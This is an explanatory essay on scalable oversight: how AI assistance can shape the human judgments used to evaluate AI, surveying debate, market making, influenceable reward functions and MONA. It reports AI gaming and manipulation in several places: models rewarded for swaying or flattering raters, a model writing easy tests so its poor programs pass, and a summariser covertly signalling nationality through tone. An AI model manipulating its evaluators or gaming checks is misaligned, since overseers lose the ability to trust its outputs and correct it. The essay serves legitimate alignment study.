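# AI assistants shaping the very judgments used to evaluate them

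## Judging an AI by opinions it helped to form

AI developers train and test their systems partly on human judgment. People mark which of a system's outputs are better, and the developer uses their marks to change the system. As the outputs get harder to judge, these people need help, and the most capable helper available is often an AI. If a question has a checkable answer, someone can later find out whether the help improved the judgments, but moral and political questions can't be checked this way. On those questions, an AI assistant can shape the opinion that a person then uses to grade an AI, possibly that same assistant.

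Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether doctors should carry out a euthanasia request from a man with dementia. He signed it before he became ill, to take effect once he no longer recognised his family. He no longer recognises them, but he seems content and doesn't remember signing. The company behind the chatbot shows two answers to an evaluator, whose judgment it uses to grade or train its AI. Answer A would honour the request and answer B would set it aside. The evaluator leans towards B. Before choosing, she consults an AI assistant, which explains that the man wrote the request for exactly this condition, that outsiders can misread contentment, and that people's earlier wishes bind others in many cases, such as wills. She picks A. Everything the assistant told her may be true and relevant, but an equally accurate briefing could have begun with how much the man seems to enjoy his days,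 and she might then have stayed with B.

Companies already do something close to this, but without the assistant. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI study that asked about 1,000 people from 19 countries to rank four chatbot answers to each of up to 20 value-laden prompts. One prompt asked whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, and another asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. The participants also wrote down what a good answer should do, and their criteria often conflicted. On the Senegal prompt, some wanted no moral or religious commentary, while others wanted the Islamic context explained. Such rankings can affect a company's rules for its models as well as the models' training. In 2025 OpenAI compared participants' rankings with its Model Spec, the company's written rules for model behaviour, to get public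 input on those rules.

### Training on human feedback

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A language model produces several answers to a prompt, and people say which they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to predict what people would prefer. The developer then adjusts the first model so that its answers score higher with the reward model. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, give the usual reason for this method: human values are too complicated to write down as rules, but people can often say which of two particular outcomes is better. They also note the drawback that a system trained this way may have no notion of truth apart from whatever answers people call best.

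Developers have since added other sources of feedback. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (2026) lists "preference selection" among the tasks of its paid crowd workers, but says the later stages of training aim for behaviour that fits a written constitution. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes an economic shift from human feedback to feedback from AI models. These changes reduce the number of human verdicts, but somebody still has to decide whether the constitution is good and whether the AI graders apply it well. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues find human judgments at every stage, from choosing the training data to auditing the finished system.

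In a discussion of their post *Human-AI Complementarity*, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues argue that humans are by definition the source of information about human values. They say an AI's action is not in line with human values if nobody would endorse it even under the best conditions for judging it. They accept that people judge badly under time pressure or without expertise, and suggest AI assistance as one way to improve those conditions.

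### Why evaluators need help

Some obstacles to good evaluation have nothing to do with AI. Irving and Askell list bias, missing knowledge and limited capacity for thought. Judging whether an injury amounts to malpractice requires knowledge of both medicine and law, and nobody can compare all possible transit systems for a city in an afternoon. More capable AI adds another obstacle because it can give plausible answers that are wrong in ways that are hard to notice. Training can make this worse. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that a system optimised for human approval will tend to lose the errors that reviewers catch and keep the ones they miss. Approval is then poor evidence of correctness on tasks where human judgment is systematically flawed.

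Researchers are interested in giving evaluators an AI to help them. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) defines AI-assisted deliberation as a computer system's capacity to help people reflect on information and reach decisions that they reflectively endorse. It compares these people to a busy executive, who makes better decisions by relying on good advisers but, through that reliance, can also be manipulated by them, accidentally or deliberately. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) describe a "dependency trap" in which people want AI to extend their abilities where expert judgment is scarce or unreliable, but need human judgment in those same areas to know whether the AI is reliable.

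### Sandwiching experiments

Researchers can test whether assistance improves evaluation using a design called sandwiching. They choose a task on which the model's ability falls between that of non-experts, who cannot do or check the task unaided, and that of experts, who can. The non-experts try to get good work out of the model without help from the experts, who only score the result at the end. This puts the non-experts in roughly the position everyone would be in with an AI that outperformed all human experts, except that in the experiment, experts can still check the work.

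In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran an early experiment of this kind at Anthropic. Participants answered multiple-choice exam questions up to professional level, and multiple-choice questions about stories of around 5,000 words with a five-minute limit, which was too short to read the story. They could chat freely with an unreliable language model. On the exam questions, people alone got 57% right, the model alone got 66% at best, and people using the model got 75%. On the story questions, the figures were 49%, 67% and 77%. Published estimates for human experts were 90% or more on both.

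Participants did better with the model's help, but they were sometimes overconfident. Their average confidence on the exam questions rose from 54% to 80%, and when their combined vote reached the top of the confidence scale, nominally 99%, it was right 81% of the time. Some participants accepted false claims because the model stated them confidently and made them sound plausible. Recchia and colleagues later reanalysed the data and found that on the exam questions, assisted participants were less likely to be right when the conversation lasted more than one turn. They suggest that people may have answered what they happened to know and deferred to the model on the rest. That strategy raises scores even if people can't catch the model's mistakes, but it stops helping once the model knows everything the person does. This explanation is plausible, though harder questions could also lead to both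 longer conversations and wrong answers.

Researchers still use the design. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies it to users who lack the expertise to check software, and measures success by how closely non-expert supervision approaches expert supervision. Every version of the design needs a trusted standard to measure against, and this requirement matters for moral and political questions. Bowman and colleagues used questions with known answers instead of experts. Bowkis and colleagues, who want to test oversight of open-ended research, propose tasks that experts can grade or research problems whose solutions are already known. Irving and Askell point out that without a source of truth, nobody can measure whether a method produced the correct answer.

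In the case of the man with dementia, there is no upper layer of experts, because moral philosophers know the arguments better than most people do but disagree about the conclusion. A researcher who chose one school of them as the experts would have settled the moral question by designing the experiment that way.

### Idealized judgment as the standard

Irving and Askell propose defining the correct answer through the evaluator. It is the answer she would give if someone pointed out her biases in a way that helped her avoid them, and if she had access to all the world's knowledge and could think for as long as she liked. Philosophers call this end point reflective equilibrium. A more general name is idealized judgment, meaning what a person would conclude with more time, more knowledge and sound reflection. Irving and Askell leave open whether some actions are objectively good, for the practical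 reason that objective goodness, if it exists, is not yet available as a target for training.

They say it is unclear whether reflective equilibrium is a well-defined concept for actual humans, and they expect disagreements between people and between cultures to remain even after people reach it. A commenter on the post by Bridgers and colleagues raised a related worry, that people's conclusions can depend on semi-arbitrary changes to their reading lists or to how the arguments are framed. If so, one person might have several idealized judgments, depending on what she read first.

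Nobody can observe an idealized judgment, so researchers try to approximate it. Irving and Askell suggest asking whether a person prefers A or B in light of some argument, instead of just asking which she prefers. If an AI chooses the argument, it helps set the standard by which it is judged.

### The loop

A little notation makes the structure easier to see. Let *s* be the evaluator's state when the question arrives: what she knows, believes and cares about. Assistance *a* moves her to a new state *s′*. In that state she gives a verdict on an answer *y*, written *v*(*y*, *s′*), which is 1 if she approves and 0 if she does not. Training then makes the system more likely to produce whatever preceded a 1:

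*s* → (assistance *a*) → *s′* → verdict *v*(*y*, *s′*) → reward for the system that produced *a*

A model most obviously influences its own evaluation when it both writes the answer and explains the issue to the person judging it. Using separate models does not necessarily prevent this. In recursive reward modelling, an oversight method that Bowman and colleagues survey, people supervise a model with help from a second model that criticises it, and they supervise the critic the same way. The critic's reward then also depends on judgments that AI help may have shaped.

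The answer key to an exam stays the same whatever the assistant tells the evaluator. Idealized judgment is supposed to provide a similarly fixed standard. If *z* is the state in which the evaluator has all the knowledge and time she could use, the correct verdict is *v*(*y*, *z*). But she never reaches *z*. A developer can record her verdicts in *s* and *s′*, but they don't show whether *a* moved her towards *z* or away from it.

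Suppose 100 evaluators judge the answer that would honour the man's request. Before assistance 50 approve it, and afterwards 70 do, with nobody moving the other way. The same counts could arise in two ways. The 20 people who changed their minds may have realised for the first time that the man wrote the request for precisely the time when he could no longer confirm it, which is a reason they could weigh. Or the assistant may have talked them round by dwelling on the most harrowing cases of decline and passing over this man's contentment.

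An answer key would distinguish an assistant that informs evaluators from one that only persuades them, but it would take several questions, because persuasion can also lead people to a true conclusion. Suppose that half the answers under review are right and half are wrong, and that evaluators initially approve 50 out of 100 answers of each kind. An assistant that informs them will raise approval of the right answers and lower approval of the wrong ones, while one that persuades them to accept any answer will raise approval of both.

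| | Approvals when the answer is right | Approvals when the answer is wrong | Verdicts that match the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before assistance | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 50% |
| After an assistant that informs | 70 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 70% |
| After an assistant that talks people round | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 50% |

Without a key, nobody can sort the answers into the two middle columns, and the last column cannot be filled in at all.

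### Before or after

The developer could grade by the views people held before the assistant spoke. This prevents the assistant's influence from raising its score, but also gives it no credit for anything it taught. Imagine a rival answer that repeats what most of the 100 people already assumed, and that 60 of them approve of before the explanation and 40 after it. The rival wins by 60 to 50 on the earlier views but loses by 40 to 70 on the later ones. If the explanation was sound, grading on the earlier views penalises the answer that people prefer once they understand the issue.

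Grading by the later views has the opposite fault. The score of 70 is the same whether the assistant informed people or merely persuaded them, and if a slanted briefing would have raised approval to 80, training will favour it. Letting people rate the assistance itself may not fix this. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, users prefer fluent, agreeable answers that inspire confidence, even when these encourage over-reliance (accepting an assistant's verdict when it is wrong).

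*Constructive Alignment* (2026) favours judging an AI by the person's later views. It argues that relying on preferences expressed during the interaction favours earlier or momentary states, when people may come to regret what pleased them at the time and to affirm what felt burdensome. It therefore adds a test of reflective endorsement, which scores the whole course of events τ by the person's preferences at the end, θ<sub>T</sub>. This test handles regret well but is less helpful with influence, because θ<sub>T</sub> is itself partly a product of τ. An AI that changed what the person cares about would be judged by preferences it had helped to form. The paper mentions endorsement over a window of time as an alternative to a single end point, but later moments in the window also come after the influence.

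There are four positions on this dilemma. Supporters of debate, in which two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge, think that this opposition can keep the AIs from misleading the judge. Others want to change the training objective so that an assistant gains nothing by changing the judge's mind. A third group accepts influence on evaluators as long as it works by informing them, and objects only to manipulation, which bypasses or misuses their reasoning. Sceptics reply that when people reflect with an AI's help, their endorsement of the conclusions, however firm, doesn't show that the reflection was reliable.

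## The view that opposed assistants keep assisted judgment honest

An assistant that briefs an evaluator alone can leave out whatever would weaken its case, such as the contentment of the man with dementia. Supporters of debate want to give the evaluator a second AI that gains by pointing out the omission. They accept grading by her later views, provided that an opponent has had the chance to contest everything that shaped them. She then only has to recognise a slant once the opponent has shown it to her, which should be much easier than spotting it by herself. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

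### How a debate runs

Two AI debaters, Alice and Bob, each answer a question, and their answers may be the same. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which debater said the most true and useful things. One debater's win is the other's loss, and training makes both better at winning. After training, the developer can skip the debate and use the opening answer, since a debater trained against a strong opponent should open with the answer it can best defend.

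Suppose two assistants debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge might have felt sure of Bali before Alice's objection and of Alaska just after it, so her confidence can't be used to decide when to stop. The debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that would change her mind.

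This exchange covers very few of the considerations that bear on the choice, and omits, for example, the beaches and the price of the flight. Irving and colleagues compare all the possible arguments to a tree, with a branch for every reply, and a debate to one path through it. If both debaters are strong, one path is evidence about the whole tree, because a debater with a better line of argument would have taken it. Similarly, an amateur can compare two professional Go players by seeing who wins, without understanding their moves.

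### Why lying should lose

The method assumes that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. If so, debaters who play well should become honest, because neither could gain by switching to a lie that the other would expose. Irving and colleagues regard this assumption as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others.

Counting prime numbers shows how it could work. Suppose Alice says how many primes there are below one million. The judge can't count them, so Alice also has to give the count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and so on. After about 20 rounds a single number is left, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. Bob can always expose a false total this way, but he can't win if Alice told the truth.

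The general version needs some notation. Let *H* be the judge's verdict, which is 1 if she sides with Alice. If Alice makes one statement *x* about a question *q* and Bob makes one reply *y*, Alice can win when

∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1

In words, some statement convinces the judge whatever Bob replies. Longer debates add alternating steps of the same kind. Irving and colleagues prove that with enough rounds and perfect play, a judge who can only make quick checks can settle any problem in PSPACE. This is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, even if it would take an astronomically long time. They offer the result as an analogy, since real debaters don't play perfectly and people aren't algorithms.

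"AI Safety via Debate" also reports a small experiment in which a machine judge had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels of the image. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with random pixels, and 88.9% of the time when an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The liar couldn't misreport a pixel and had to commit to one false digit in advance. Without that commitment, accuracy was 74.4%, because the liar could adapt its story.

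Irving and colleagues acknowledge that training AIs to be convincing sounds like training them to deceive. They considered rewarding both debaters for honesty instead, but a developer has no independent definition of honesty to reward, and the debaters could collude on consistent lies. Keeping them opposed gives each a reason to expose the other's lies. Debaters also don't have to defend an assigned side, so neither is required to fool the judge.

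The claim about lying can fail when neither debater fully understands the argument. A dishonest debater can give a long, complicated argument with a flaw that neither side can find. The honest debater can say only that something seems wrong, and the dishonest one can reply that a real flaw would be easy to point out. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Irving said that researchers discovered this problem in debates between people and still have no good solution. Irving also said that nobody can yet prove, even in a simplified setting, that any current method of this kind will keep working as AI becomes superhuman. Current models can argue back and forth for only a couple of turns before their accuracy drops.

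### Where a moral debate ends

The debate about primes ends in a fact that the judge can check. A debate about the man with dementia may end in a claim that she can judge only by her own sense of what is right, for example that a wish he no longer remembers still binds his doctors. Irving and colleagues recognise that someone could trust debate on simple factual questions and still doubt that it would talk people out of mistaken moral sentiments. People tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, so a debater might win by opening with a falsehood that the judge already accepts.

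Moral considerations are also hard to combine. Counts of primes add up, so a mistake in the total must show up in one of the parts. There is no agreed way to add the man's earlier wish to his present contentment, and two judges who accept all the same points could still weigh them differently. Irving and colleagues are unsure that debate gives the right result when considerations don't combine by a simple operation such as addition. Bowkis and colleagues have a related worry that debate has no good method for combining research findings whose errors are correlated. Moral arguments could have the same problem. Ten arguments for honouring the man's request may look independent, but if they all depend on the premise that an earlier wish outranks a later feeling, they can all fail together.

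In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell argue that debate can amplify a judge's strengths or her weaknesses. It could lead a judge who drops a bias once someone points it out to conclusions she would never have reached alone, but a judge who likes hearing her biases confirmed would teach the debaters to confirm them, and her verdicts would get worse. Irving and Askell suspect that debate works above some threshold of judging ability and fails below it, but they don't know which side people are on. Using a panel of judges doesn't remove this uncertainty, because a majority vote improves accuracy when the judges are slightly better than chance and reduces it when they are slightly worse. They hope that researchers can find or train unusually good judges, as forecasting researchers have found amateurs who predict world events better than many professionals.

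Researchers could partly test debate on moral questions without an answer key. They could ask the judge for her opinion at several points. If every statement still swings her to the other side near the end, the debate isn't working. Irving and Askell suggest another test based on an experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, who sent employers otherwise identical CVs under white-sounding and African American-sounding names and found that the name affected the response. Nobody knows which applicants deserved a call, but most people agree that the name shouldn't matter. Researchers could therefore check whether a few steps of debate reduce the name's effect. This would show whether debate reduces a bias that people already condemn, which is easier than showing that it improves their views on a question like euthanasia.

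Some moral questions may stay open however long the debate lasts. The judge can then reward a debater for showing that the question can't be settled, as long as the opponent is free to dispute that claim. Irving and Askell think an AI can usually handle such disagreement by choosing an action that is reasonable on either view, or by waiting while people deliberate. But in the dementia case, waiting means the doctors don't carry out the request, which is what answer B recommends.

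### Market making

A debate shows the judge the best case for each of two answers. Evan Hubinger's 2020 proposal, *AI safety via market making*, is meant instead to find the opinion the judge would hold after hearing every argument that could sway her. One model, the predictor, estimates the probability that she will end up saying yes to a question. Another, the adversary, looks for the argument that will move this estimate furthest. The predictor then revises its estimate, and the two repeat the process until no new argument changes the estimate much.

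Suppose the predictor starts at 50% for honouring the man's request. The adversary explains that the man wrote it for this condition, and the estimate rises to 70%. The adversary then describes the man's contentment, and the estimate falls to 55%. Later arguments move it less and less, and it settles at 60%. The evaluator reads all the arguments and gives her own final probability, and training rewards the predictor for how close its estimate was to hers at each step. The developer keeps the predictor and discards the adversary. A well-trained predictor would start near 60%, because it would already have allowed for the arguments on both sides.

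The name comes from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price reflects an event's probability. A trader who could influence the event would make money by betting on it and then changing the odds. If the price stays stable even when such a trader is present, it must already account for anything the trader could do. In Hubinger's version, the event is the evaluator's opinion, and the trader is an adversary that influences it with arguments. The adversary must optimize only its next argument, because otherwise it could collect more reward by releasing information in small pieces.

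Under this procedure, an assistant gains little from a one-sided briefing if a later argument will undo its effect. But an opinion that no argument would change can still be wrong, and Hubinger accepts that people might find false arguments more convincing than true ones. A commenter on the post added that the adversary looks for the most persuasive argument in a given direction, which may not be the most relevant. The estimate might also never settle if, for every answer, there is some argument that would change the evaluator's mind. This may be the case for moral questions with strong arguments on both sides.

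Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tried a version in which the same language model played both roles. On everyday moral dilemmas from advice forums, accuracy rose by about 6 points on average for the Qwen models and about 1 point for the GPT and Llama models. On questions about justice, it rose by 10 points for the Qwen models and fell by about 1 for the other two families. No person took part, and the predictor revised its own opinion instead of forecasting someone else's. The procedure could stop once the last three estimates were within 0.2 of each other, so an estimate that had just moved from 0.45 to 0.6 could count as settled. The gains show that arguments help some models match a dataset's labels, but that is weak evidence that a predictor could find a person's settled view.

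### Letting the opponent overwrite answers

Both methods depend on the person who makes the final judgment. Random mistakes average out if more people answer the same question, but mistakes that everyone shares do not. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), Irving, then at the UK government's AI Security Institute, looked for a form of debate that would be safe if people were wrong fairly rarely, even if nobody knew on which questions.

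The proposal treats human judgment as an oracle *H*, meaning a source that the debaters can consult but not look inside. It assumes that *H* is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions *x* drawn from a distribution μ, which specifies how often each question comes up:

Pr<sub>*x*∼μ</sub>(*H*(*x*) is wrong) ≤ ε

Alice tries to establish a claim and Bob tries to defeat it. Bob first chooses a rule *R* that marks some questions, with *R*(*x*) = 1 for a marked question and 0 for any other. If the debate consults *H* on a marked question, Bob can replace the human answer with any answer he likes. His marks have to stay within the same limit:

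Pr<sub>*x*∼μ</sub>(*R*(*x*) = 1) ≤ ε

If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that still holds when any such fraction of the answers is wrong.

This lets Bob correct people's mistakes. Suppose Alice's claim is false and seems true only because people are wrong about certain questions. By assumption, those questions make up no more than ε of the total. If Bob can identify them, he can mark them all and put in the right answers, and the claim fails. But he can use the same power against true claims, so Alice's defeat doesn't show that she was wrong.

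Take 10,000 equally likely questions and set ε at 1%. Bob can overwrite up to 100 answers. An argument that rests on only 50 human answers cannot survive, even if any one of them would be enough to support it, because Bob can overwrite them all. Alice needs many more supports that don't depend on one another:

| Alice's argument | Answers Bob must overwrite to defeat it | Result when Bob can overwrite 100 |
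|---|---|---|
| Rests on 50 answers and needs all of them | 1 | Alice loses |
| Rests on 50 answers and needs any one of them | 50 | Alice loses |
| Rests on 400 answers and needs more than half of them | 200 | Alice wins |

In practice, Bob couldn't list his marks because there would be far too many questions. Irving proposes saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate begins. Whenever a question for *H* comes up, Cliff says whether to mark it, and the system resets him each time so that his earlier answers can't influence later ones. The developer can check Cliff by sampling questions from μ. With ε at 1%, Cliff should mark no more than about 10 of 1,000 sampled questions. Cliff would have to think out a great deal in advance, and Irving admits he isn't sure how to avoid this.

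### Choosing the questions and the error rate

The protection depends on which questions μ contains. It could describe the questions people normally face, or the questions that trained debaters put to them. People could be right about 99% of ordinary moral questions, while the debaters steer towards strange cases that fall almost entirely within the other 1%. Developers can see what the debaters ask, so they could measure errors on those questions, but they would still have to assume that people usually answer them correctly. Irving raises this difficulty and works out the rest of the protocol on the assumption that μ is known.

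Wei Dai, commenting on the post, gave an example in which Alice loses even though the oracle never makes a mistake. Suppose the oracle can determine whether any given program will eventually stop, and Alice wants to show that one particular program will. If she can't prove it herself, she needs the oracle's answers about that program and others relevant to it. These programs are a tiny fraction of all programs, so Bob can overwrite every answer that would help her.

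A moral question could have the same structure. Suppose the case for honouring the man's request depends on people's answers to 60 of the 10,000 questions, all about whether earlier wishes bind someone who no longer holds them. Alice wins if more than half of these answers support her, but Bob can overwrite 100 answers, enough to change all 60. If the list had contained 300 such questions, he could have overwritten only a third of them, and Alice would have won. Whoever writes the list can therefore affect the verdict by adding variations on one theme. But if people are wrong about the principle behind all 300 answers, they are wrong on at least 3% of the list, and the assumption about ε fails.

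Wei Dai also asked how anyone could set ε when many of the questions have no known answers to check against. Irving replied that putting more resources into a question sometimes produces a more accurate answer. A developer who knew μ could sample 1,000 questions, give them to larger teams with more expertise and time, and count how often their answers differed from the original ones. If they differed on 10 questions, 1% would be a reasonable first estimate of ε. This would catch errors caused by haste or ignorance, but would miss any moral mistake that the teams shared with everyone else. Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, pointed out that people err more when they are tired, rushed or manipulated, and that manipulation can push their errors in a predictable direction. An error rate measured with rested experts could therefore be too low for a judge facing two AIs trained to persuade her.

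Irving's other suggestion was to raise ε until the system stops making progress on its intended work, then lower it a little. Irving called this option less than amazing but expected developers to need it for many safety settings. It sets ε near the highest level at which the system still makes progress, whatever people's actual error rate may be. With the original 60 questions, a developer who wanted an answer about the man with dementia could cut ε to 0.2%. Bob could then overwrite only 20 answers, and Alice would win with the other 40, although nobody would have learned anything more about whether those 40 were right.

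## The view that an assistant must gain nothing by changing the judge's mind

Debaters win by changing the judge's mind, and debate relies on an opponent to keep them honest. Other researchers would rather remove the reward for changing the judge's mind. They think the fault lies in the training objective, because if changing the judge's mind leads to a better grade, training will reinforce whatever changes it. Nobody has to intend this, since training tries many outputs and makes the ones that score well more likely.

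*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) shows how to find such incentives by drawing arrows from causes to effects. If a path leads from the agent's action, through something in its surroundings, to its reward, the agent may have an incentive to control whatever lies on that path. When an assistant briefs an evaluator, one such path leads from the briefing through her opinion to the grade.

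*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. The assistant was trained to maximise her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health turned out to satisfy her more than encouraging good habits did. So the assistant supports her unhealthy eating, and she ends up truly satisfied, though she might have been horrified by this outcome when she made the request.

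### A person whose standards can change

Researchers usually describe this kind of training with a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one reward function that scores each step. Carroll and colleagues replace the single reward function with a family of them and call the result a Dynamic Reward MDP, or DR-MDP. It has five parts:

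- *S*, the possible states of the world outside the person's head
- Θ, the person's possible cognitive states
- *A*, the AI's possible actions
- *T*, the probabilities of the next world state and the next cognitive state, given the current ones and the AI's action
- *R*<sub>θ</sub>, a reward function for each cognitive state θ, which gives the person's rating of any step when in that state

Here, θ is the evaluator's cognitive state, which includes everything that affects her ratings, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. This state was written *s* earlier, but *s* now means the world around her. A briefing is an action that can change θ, so she may rate the same answer differently afterwards.

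In the paper's main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first, Bob rates being shown one at −100 and being left alone at 10. Seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates being shown another at 100 and being left alone at −100. If the system stops, he returns to his original state.

Suppose the system maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step. Over two steps, showing him conspiracy theories gives a total of −100 + 100 = 0, while leaving him alone gives 20. Over three steps the totals are 100 and 30, and over ten steps they are 800 and 100. Influencing Bob gives the higher total whenever the horizon, the number of steps the system optimises over, exceeds two, because the original Bob's objection counts only once while the new Bob's approval counts at every later step.

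Making the original Bob's objection larger would only delay the point at which the gains from influencing him outweigh it. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simple class of DR-MDPs with two cognitive states and a change that can't be undone. If the person's average rating per step can be higher after the change than under any policy that avoids it, the best policy over a long enough horizon is to change the person.

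### Which ratings count

Adding up Bob's ratings as he gives them is only one possible objective, called real-time reward. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time come close to it. The designer could instead score every step by Bob's cognitive state at the start, θ<sub>0</sub>, or by his cognitive state at the end, θ<sub>*H*</sub>. Over three steps, the totals are:

| Objective | Sum over steps *t* | Leave Bob alone | Show him conspiracy theories |
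|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | *R*<sub>θ<sub>*t*</sub></sub> | 30 | 100 |
| Initial reward | *R*<sub>θ<sub>0</sub></sub> | 30 | −300 |
| Final reward | *R*<sub>θ<sub>*H*</sub></sub> | 30 | 300 |

Initial reward corresponds to grading by the evaluator's views before assistance, and final reward to grading by her views afterwards. The AI has most to gain from influence under final reward, because the total no longer includes the original Bob's objection. Even over a single step, influence yields a reward of 100, compared with 10 without it. Carroll and colleagues liken standard RLHF to this objective because people rate a model's answer after reading it. A model could then gain by flattering the rater, sounding authoritative or hiding information. They regard sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, as an example.

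Real-time reward has another weakness when it adds up ratings given in different states of mind. Suppose a person rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0. Influence makes her more generous, and she then rates inaction at 25 and influence at 20. She prefers inaction in both states, yet over ten steps the AI receives 50 for doing nothing and 180 for influencing her every time. An assistant could raise its ratings in the same way by putting evaluators in a better mood, without convincing them of anything.

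Scoring an assistant by the person's initial preferences means that later changes of mind can't improve the score, but it also rewards the assistant for preserving whatever the person thought at the start. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the developer learns his preferences, the highest-scoring policy is to keep showing them to him. If he happened to stop believing them, the system would influence him again, against his current wishes. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob again later may not help, because if the system has kept him in the same state, he will give the same answer.

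Initial reward can also lead an assistant to move people out of the state of mind that the reward is based on. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek badly wants to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that scores everything by his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, while he rates every step at −10. So an assistant that ignores a person's later judgment may still change the person's mind.

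### More cautious objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. Some of the others try to limit influence directly. "Natural shifts" reward uses the ratings a person would have given at each stage if the AI had done nothing. "Privileged" reward treats one cognitive state as authoritative throughout. That state could be the one behind an evaluator's idealized judgment, if anyone could observe it.

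The table gives the best policy under each objective in three of their examples. In the third, clickbait in a news feed gets a click now but leaves the user disillusioned. Bob starts without the taste for conspiracy theories, and the user starts by trusting the feed.

| Objective | Ratings that count | Bob | Derek | Clickbait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those at each moment | Influence | Leave alone | Only at the last step |
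| Final | Those at the end | Influence | Influence | Avoid |
| Initial | Those at the start | Leave alone | Influence | Use |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have given without the AI | Leave alone | Influence | Use |
| Constrained real-time | Those at each moment, but the AI may not alter how the person's mind develops | Leave alone | Leave alone | Avoid |
| Myopic | The rating of the next step only | Leave alone | Influence | Use |
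| Privileged | Those of one chosen cognitive state | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Those of every cognitive state the person could reach | Leave alone | Leave alone | Avoid |

Only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD avoid bad influence in all three cases, both by recommending inaction each time. ParetoUD combines Pareto efficiency with "unambiguous desirability". A policy qualifies only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by the standards of every cognitive state. The designer then picks a qualifying policy that no other qualifying policy can improve on by one state's standards without being worse by another's.

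This test allows some influence. Carroll and colleagues imagine Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor thinks staying undecided is the worst outcome and would still think so after becoming either one, so the AI may encourage either career. But people's possible selves often disagree, as Bob's do, and then inaction may be the only policy that passes. They conclude that each of the eight objectives either permits undesirable influence or is too risk-averse to be practical.

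An evaluator's assistant can't help her by doing nothing. Under the constrained objective, if she wouldn't otherwise hear that the man with dementia wrote his request to apply in exactly this condition, and hearing it would change her opinion, the assistant couldn't tell her. The constraint doesn't distinguish this fact from a slanted account of his decline.

### Shortening the horizon

Influencing Bob increases the system's reward only after two steps, so a developer could train the system to optimise over fewer steps, which is called shortening its horizon. This prevents some kinds of influence, because a system that optimises over three steps can't plan for a reward that takes ten. It also reduces the reward from slow influence. But clickbait works within a single step, and a system with a short horizon doesn't account for the later harms. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this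 reason. Carroll and colleagues warn that lengthening the horizon to get rid of clickbait could reward the system for fostering addiction instead.

A system designed with a short horizon can also end up optimizing over a longer one. Around 2016, YouTube chose each video by predicting how much the user would watch over the whole session. The system picked one video at a time, but each prediction depended on what the user and the system would do next. Carroll and colleagues show that such a system approaches the policy ordinary long-horizon training would have found if its developer keeps retraining it on its own results and its predictions are accurate enough.

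Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, worked out a version of the short horizon for language models at Google DeepMind. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the rewards that follow it. MONA credits it only with its immediate reward *r*<sup>*I*</sup> and an approval score *r*<sup>*A*</sup>, in which an overseer estimates how useful the action will be later:

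chosen action = the *a* that maximises *r*<sup>*I*</sup>(*s*, *a*) + *r*<sup>*A*</sup>(*s*, *a*)

The system can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer can see the point of.

One experiment with MONA resembles an assistant shaping its own evaluation. A Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote test cases for a programming task, then wrote a program that had to pass them. An AI grader checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests and then poor programs that passed them. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests and higher on a separate set of good ones. Both methods used the same feedback. The researchers designed the task to produce this problem, so the experiment shows that MONA can work, but not how often developers will need it.

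A briefing followed by an answer has the same structure as the tests followed by the program. Under MONA, the briefing would earn credit for how useful an overseer expected it to be, and no more if the evaluator later approved the assistant's answer. The overseer's estimate must not depend on what happens next. In another experiment, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, and a frozen model then decided on the loan. When the approval score was based on the outcome of that decision, the first model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries.

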